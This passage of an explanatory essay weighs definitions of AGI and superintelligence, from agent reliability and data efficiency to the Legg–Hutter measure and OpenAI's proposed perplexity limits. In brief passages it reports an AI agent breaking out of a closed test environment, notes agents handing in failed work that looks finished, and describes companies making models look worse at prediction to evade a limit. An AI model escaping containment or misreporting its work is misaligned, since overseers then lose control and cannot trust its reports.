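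Brockman is right in principle. We judge whether a colleague has learned the job by how they do it, without knowing where in their brain the knowledge is. But something else he said in the interview gives a reason to doubt that notes can produce the same behaviour. OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year painstakingly writing "skills", instructions that show a model how the company does things. Some of these now make Astra perform worse. Astra evidently needs less guidance, which is good news, but this also means that notes that help one model can hinder its successor.

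Developers eventually train new models, which can learn from the failures of the old ones. In that sense, OpenAI learns continually even though its released models don't. This is little help to a customer who needs a model to learn their office's unusual invoicing procedure.

We expect people to retain what they learn at work, and an employee who needed the same correction every week would soon lose the job. But Henry Molaison remained intelligent after an operation left him unable to form lasting memories of new events. Lasting learning is therefore a fairer requirement for doing a job than for being intelligent.

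Researchers could test Brockman's view without looking at any weights. They could give an agent and a few new employees the same unfamiliar job for three months, with the same feedback, and measure how much each improved. Comparing the agent with a second copy whose notes were wiped every night would show how much of its improvement came from learning. If the agent improved as much as the people did, and no engineer had tidied its notes, this gap would be closed, whatever the mechanism.

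### Reliability on long tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

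These figures probably overstate the agents' abilities a little, because researchers have no reason to assign tasks they expect the agents to fail. But the success rate doubled in seven months. If the odds of success kept growing at that pace, the agents would complete about 87% of such tasks by the end of 2027, when the wager ends. This forecast is very uncertain because it relies on only two measurements.

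Huxiu gives another measure for GPT-6. The time it can work independently is 12 hours if you accept a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes if you want 80%. Some drop is inevitable. If the model had the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of work, it would reach 80% on tasks of

12 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours

The real figure is less than a third of that. So GPT-6 fails at some quite short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones. This jaggedness makes the length of a task a poor guide to whether you can trust the model with it.

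GPT-6 can complete half of all 12-hour tasks, yet OpenAI's agents can't complete half of the two-to-four-hour ones. This is probably because tests like GPT-6's use neat tasks with a clear finish, while real research tasks are messier. Marcus expected Astra to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where somebody can check the answer. A small shop in San Francisco run by an AI had problems of this kind. Many people lose money on a new shop, but most know they have to pay the rent. According to Huxiu, the AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months.

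Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint in 2025. He said that models which win gold medals at the mathematics olympiad can still slip on school-level problems, and he listed consistency, long-term planning and continual learning among the things AGI still needed. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus repeats his old warning that language models are unreliable and cites studies in which companies got little return on their spending. He concedes that models may be improving, but doubts that they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That is an argument about investment, and a generally intelligent model could still lose money for its investors. He also suggests that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a recent Microsoft outage, but this is a guess.

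People also make mistakes and have uneven skills. A researcher who is good at watching training runs might be hopeless at inference code, but they would usually know it and say so. An agent that fails at 54% of its tasks is still very useful to its manager if it stops and asks for help each time. If it hands in failed work that looks finished, the manager has to check everything, including the 46% that was fine. So a higher success rate alone wouldn't close the gap with people. The agents would need to match competent staff on a random sample of the company's work, chosen by someone who doesn't know what the agents are good at, and to notice their own failures about as often as the staff do.

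### Learning from less and inventing more

Joscha Bach's objection would apply even to perfectly reliable agents. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need vast computing power for the simplest query, and would be "much more compact than us" while learning and reasoning much better than we do. No human is truly intelligent by this standard, because it requires learning much better than humans do.

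A fairer version compares models with children. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 100,000 times as much language. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to build a different kind of AI, thinks counting words misses most of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by his estimate the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

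16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text will never be enough and that machines have to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. If he is right about the numbers, children learn less efficiently than Bach's argument requires. But children born blind miss nearly all of that data and still learn to talk and reason, so the quantity of visual data can't be what matters most. A model that trained on only as much language as a child gets, and could then learn a new subject as fast as a teenager, would answer Bach's argument, but no leading model has been built that way.

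LeCun also denies that people have general intelligence. In December 2025 he argued that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to solve every possible problem. LeCun then said they mostly disagreed about vocabulary. That seems right, since both think current models lack something people have.

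Ben Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it lacked a creative spark, doing nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That may well be true of his own work, but he is an AI researcher with decades of experience, and few people would meet that standard either. His criticism is also hard to reconcile with this year's proofs of conjectures that specialists had failed for decades to prove.

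The objection still holds in one respect, because people chose those conjectures. Hassabis has suggested testing for this deeper kind of creativity by training a model only on what physicists knew in about 1911, then seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be very strong evidence of such creativity, but failure would tell us less, because only one person came up with the theory at the time. The model might also fail for lack of training data, since far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model. Until models need less data, the test would measure both Bach's gap and Goertzel's.

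### Hands

Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their wager because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The omission helps Brundage, because robots are further behind than chatbots.

Robots are further along in some tasks than in others. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and the company's published comparison with human drivers, which the AGI Society cites, found that the taxis had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and Waymo's cars can't do household tasks such as making coffee. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed that a robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often made mistakes. Nobody seems to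 have publicly shown one robot that can do most of what a person does around the house.

One reason is a shortage of data. Open X-Embodiment, another project on the AGI Society's list, pooled about a million recorded examples of movement from 22 kinds of robot. Language models train on trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons, but somebody usually has to operate a robot to record what it should do.

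Whether AGI should require physical skill depends on what the term is for. We call people intelligent without requiring physical skill, so it would be inconsistent to require it of a machine on the grounds that intelligence needs it. LeCun argues instead that a system needs experience of the physical world to understand it. One could test that understanding without a robot, by asking the system questions about unfamiliar objects.

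If AGI is defined by the work it can do, as in OpenAI's charter, physical ability matters a great deal. Nurses, plumbers and cooks do economically valuable work, and a model without a body can't replace them, however well it understands what they do. A reasonable test would send a robot into a hundred kitchens it had never seen to cook a simple meal in each, with no remote operator. If it managed about as well as a house guest would, and the same system could also do office work, it would be hard to name an ordinary job that it was physically unable to learn.

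## Superintelligence as the milestone to watch instead

People could argue for years about whether AGI must be able to cook a meal or remember an office's invoicing procedure. They might argue less if the milestone were a system that clearly outperformed every human. Several leaders of AI companies now prefer to talk about such a system, and Sam Altman has proposed treating AGI as a milestone already passed.

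### Who wants to move on from AGI

Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. On the Big Technology podcast that December, he suggested that people agree AGI had gone by and define superintelligence instead. He proposed defining it as a system that would make a better president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help. He compared this to chess, where for some years a human and a program together could beat a program alone, but eventually the human only made the program worse.

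OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how an earlier milestone, the popular idea of the Turing test, "went whooshing by" and daily life kept going.

At an event for start-up founders in June 2025, Elon Musk defined "digital superintelligence" as AI that is smarter than any human at anything, and expected it that year or the next. With less than a month of 2026 left, no publicly known system fits that definition. Even if "anything" covers only mental tasks, OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At Davos in January 2026, Musk expected AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2026 or 2027, and AI smarter than all of humanity by about 2030 or 2031.

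Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has also used two definitions. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a talk the following month, he described a common belief in San Francisco that computers would be smarter than the sum of humans within six years. Mark Zuckerberg, who set up Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, defined superintelligence to investors as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

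The best reason for the change is that the human level is an arbitrary point, as Ben Goertzel told Musser. Nothing special happens to a chess program when it matches the world champion, and its developers can keep improving it. Supporters of the new term also hope to avoid the dispute over which people AGI has to match, and at which tasks. The consequences they care about most, such as cures that no researcher has found or a loss of human control, would come from AI that can do what people can't.

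The human level does matter for other purposes. A bridge's height is an arbitrary point on the scale of lorry heights, but a driver still needs to know whether the lorry will fit under it. An employer can replace an accountant with AI once the AI does the accounts as well and costs less, even if it isn't better than every accountant.

### "SI" in Washington and "AI" in Beijing

In September 2026 the term entered diplomacy with a different meaning. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for the technology.

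The Chinese government doesn't seem to have adopted the term. Its statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Xinhua, the state news agency, also wrote "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026).

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Until a definition narrows the term, the US government's use of "super intelligence" covers even a spam filter. Neither government was announcing that a machine had surpassed people, though someone who read only the dialogue's name could easily think so.

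### Better than 20,000 experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, uses "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as one median human. It reserves "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks.

To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. Against 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

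The definition needs the date because any standard based on what people can do rises as their tools improve. If the experts could use whatever technology they liked, they could in theory build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem, and no machine could ever beat them.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition close to Altman's, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. They rejected it partly because AI might amplify people's abilities for a long time, which would make the standard much higher. They also thought the definition could make readers forget that people would still have to steer such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

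They define AGI less clearly than superintelligence. They equate their AGI with "Competent AGI" on DeepMind's older grid, but the grid's standard is the median *skilled* adult at each task. A system that knows no foreign language well could match the median human at translation and still be far worse than the median translator.

The next table applies three definitions to some imaginary systems. The first is Musk's, limited to mental tasks. The second is the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the third is DeepMind's.

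| Imaginary system | Better than any person at any mental task | Vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks | Better than large groups of experts at virtually all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the best person at every mental task | yes | no | only if many copies together beat the experts |
| Far better than anyone at 95% of mental tasks, below average at the rest | no | yes | depends on the copies, and on whether 95% is "virtually all" |
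| Better than a whole research field at mathematics, average at everything else | no | no | no |

The copies matter because Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If the copies worked together well, a company that owned the first system might therefore turn it into an ASI by buying more computers, without making the model more intelligent. The last system would transform mathematics but would not be a superintelligence by any of the three definitions.

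### Four pathways from AGI to ASI

*From AGI to ASI* describes four ways AI could advance from AGI to superintelligence. Several could happen at once.

The simplest is to keep scaling up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, that companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and that better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. Together these give

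1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10¹⁰, enough to run more copies of today's AI systems, for every copy running now, than there are people on Earth. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If growth were fivefold a year instead, the total after ten years would be about 1,000 times smaller.

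A second pathway is a paradigm shift, in which researchers find a kind of AI that works better than today's and replaces it, the way neural networks replaced hand-written rules. A third is a collective of AI agents. Developers can copy a program with everything it has learned, so training one specialist could supply a million of them, and the copies could share new experience much faster than people can teach each other.

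The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion from 1965. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity grows at a fixed percentage rate. If the percentage itself rises in proportion to the quantity, growth becomes hyperbolic. For example, a quantity that follows

x(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

is 1 at the start, 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1. Nothing physical can do this for long. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before that point, but nobody knows at what level of ability.

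There are many possible obstacles. Companies may run out of good training data, although AI agents can generate more by acting in simulations and in the real world. Investors may be unable to keep multiplying their spending by 2.5 every year. Research tends to need increasing effort to sustain the same rate of progress, and exponential growth in computing may produce only linear gains in ability. Today's methods could also have a natural limit.

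The computer scientist Neil Lawrence raises a more unusual worry, that machines might never get good at forming abstractions. People can take in and pass on information only slowly, so they have to form compact abstractions to think and communicate. A machine that can absorb several books in seconds has less need for them. Language models do pick up human abstractions from human text, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

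They don't predict which obstacles will prove decisive, and they add that even an ASI would not be all-powerful. It might be unable to stop ageing, for instance. They conclude, more modestly, that progress may bring a series of large changes to society rather than one great change when AGI arrives.

### Universal intelligence

Genewein and colleagues don't set exact thresholds for AGI or ASI because they regard intelligence as a continuum. Their model for this is a measure that Legg and Hutter published in 2007:

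Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that receives information and acts on it.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning a set of rules for how the world responds to the agent and what rewards it gives.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
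- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

In a simple example, two agents each press a left or right button ten times in each of two environments, earning 0.1 for each correct press. In the first environment, left is always correct. In the second, the correct button alternates, starting with left. If the shortest programs for these environments are 2 and 3 bits long, their weights are ¼ and ⅛. (Real programs would be much longer.) One agent always presses left. The other learns from its rewards and makes two mistakes in each environment while it works out the rule.

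| Agent | Left always correct (weight ¼) | Sides alternate (weight ⅛) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0.5 | ¼ × 1.0 + ⅛ × 0.5 = 0.3125 |
| Learns | 0.8 | 0.8 | ¼ × 0.8 + ⅛ × 0.8 = 0.3 |

The stubborn agent narrowly wins because it suits the simpler environment. Adding a third environment, also with a weight of ⅛, in which right is always the correct choice reverses the result. The stubborn agent earns nothing there and stays at 0.3125, while the learner earns another 0.8 × ⅛ and reaches 0.4. Legg and Hutter's sum includes every computable environment, so no fixed habit can do well in most of them.

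However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the alternating environment takes 2 bits and the other takes 3, the learner wins with only two environments, 0.3 to 0.25. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse enough choice of language can overturn the scores almost completely, so the measure is less objective than it looks.

Nobody can calculate the score anyway, because no program can compute K for every environment. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all environments in order and simulate the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. But that short program would be far less than a million bits long, so the environment's complexity couldn't be more than a million bits. Researchers can find a short program for an environment, but in general they can't prove that there is no shorter one.

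Hutter has also described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. AIXI is impossible to compute for similar reasons. Genewein and colleagues treat this agent as the far end of the continuum, which ever better superintelligences could approach but not reach. They don't use the formula to score real systems.

The continuum supports Goertzel, because the human level has no special place in the formula. But neither does the level of 20,000 humans, so if an arbitrary position on the scale disqualifies AGI as a milestone, it disqualifies superintelligence too.

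### Limits instead of a finishing line

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed developing superintelligence in stages. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarises their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit.

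Altman and Brockman want all the leading companies to adopt the limits together, so that careful ones don't fall behind. OpenAI says it has already lost time to caution, because it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, but they don't say where it should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

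They chose *perplexity* as their measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the one simple process of training a model to predict a huge body of text.

### The perplexity of four words

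Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Suppose that a model reads "Please close the door" one word at a time, and that just before each word it had given that word the following probability:

| Word | Please | close | the | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

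(8 × 8 × 2 × 2)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give each of the first two words a probability of 1/4, which would lower its perplexity to 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because a code can use short symbols for the words it gives a high probability. The first model could store the four words in 8 bits, since 2⁸ is 256, and the second could do it in 6. Hutter has long linked compression with intelligence for this reason, and since 2006 he has funded a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia.

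Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores are logarithms of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, because perplexity itself can't be below 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. The values are low because the test text came from OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

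The speed of the recent fall surprised people more than its size. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

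But perplexity can't directly measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next piece of a text and found them worse than even fairly small language models of the time. AI was therefore superhuman by this measure before ChatGPT existed. Using perplexity to set limits would require working out separately what a model with a given score can do, and nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear at which score.

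### Kaplan's reply and other objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Perplexity measures only what a model gains from pretraining, the first stage of training. As Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

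Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that OpenAI's graph barely changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet GPT-4 scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part scale of general intelligence, and GPT-5 scored 57%. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of that progress.

A company could also cheat by making its model look worse at prediction to stay within a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter "Z". It gives any text containing a "Z" a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. On a short text, even one bad guess raises perplexity a lot. If the first model above had given "door" a chance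 of one in a million, its perplexity would have been about 106 instead of 4.

An auditor would notice the missing letter, but subtler tricks might be hard to tell from honest design choices. For example, companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose another model splits "Please close the door" into eight tokens and gives the whole phrase the same probability, 1/256. Its perplexity is 256^(1/8), or 2, although its predictions are no better. A shared test set and a score per character would solve this particular problem.

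Anthropic also sees a problem with incentives, according to Lorica. A company that can't go further with the first stage of training would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods. Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and it could slow progress less than that because companies would work harder on whatever the limit still allowed.

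Pachocki had anticipated some of this. He proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and he named four problems: scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they leave out later training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some of any text is unpredictable. If a document records the toss of a fair coin, for example, no model can reliably give the actual result a probability above one half.

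Larsen and colleagues would still welcome such a limit, because even a flawed shared standard would slow companies down a little and give them something to improve. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit then ended, or if one company broke it, AI could catch up very quickly. These objections apply more to perplexity as a measure than to staged limits, and most of them would weaken if a limit combined perplexity with tests of what finished models can do. But someone would again have to choose the tests and decide how much each one counts.

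### Overtaking people one field at a time

Superintelligence may not arrive on a single date, however it is measured. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, and later progress to be uneven too. Deep Blue beat the best human chess player in 1997. In 2026, AI outdid generations of mathematicians on several famous problems but was still worse than most adults at looking after a kitchen.

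Suppose there were ten equally important fields, and AI overtook people in one of them each year from 2026 to 2035. Someone who required all ten would announce superintelligence in 2035, or in 2034 if they required only nine. AI would already be superhuman in half of the fields by 2030. The date of the announcement would depend mainly on the slowest fields, which in reality needn't be the important ones.

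Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject milestones of this kind altogether. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that if AGI were as momentous as people say, it should be obvious when somebody has built it, yet experts were already arguing about whether OpenAI's o3 qualified. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, in 1945, which left no witness in doubt.

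Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that any level of AI ability would transform the economy by itself. New technology changes how people work only after companies have found uses for it, reorganised themselves and satisfied regulators. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore think that if a company declares AGI, businesses and governments learn nothing they can act on. They might recognise the turning point later, as historians recognise the Industrial Revolution.

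Almost all of this also applies to superintelligence. If experts can't agree on whether a system matches one person, they will struggle to agree on whether it beats 20,000 people, especially as no one can assemble that many people and deny them every tool invented since 2010. A laboratory could also run a superintelligence for months while hospitals, courts and building firms carried on much as before.

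Anyone who waits for superintelligence may also miss effects that come sooner. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if companies stopped increasing their spending, the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would then cost

$1,000,000,000 / 4¹⁰ ≈ $950

in ten years. This would make the abilities of today's best systems cheap enough for almost anyone, without any further advance towards superintelligence. Those abilities are already considerable. The examples in *From AGI to ASI* include AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. The second ability is as useful to a burglar as to a locksmith, and it needs no one to reorganise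 a factory first.

Schmidt made a related complaint in a New York Times article written with Selina Xu in August 2025, five months after *Superintelligence Strategy*. He worried that Silicon Valley was so focused on reaching AGI that it was missing chances to use existing AI.

Security flaws are an exception to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow adoption, because an attacker can use AI to exploit them whether or not the victim has adopted it. Recursive improvement could be a larger exception. An AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals or courts to change, so ability could rise very fast before most of the economy had adjusted to the previous model. But the company could measure that acceleration as it happened, long before people could agree that the result was a superintelligence.
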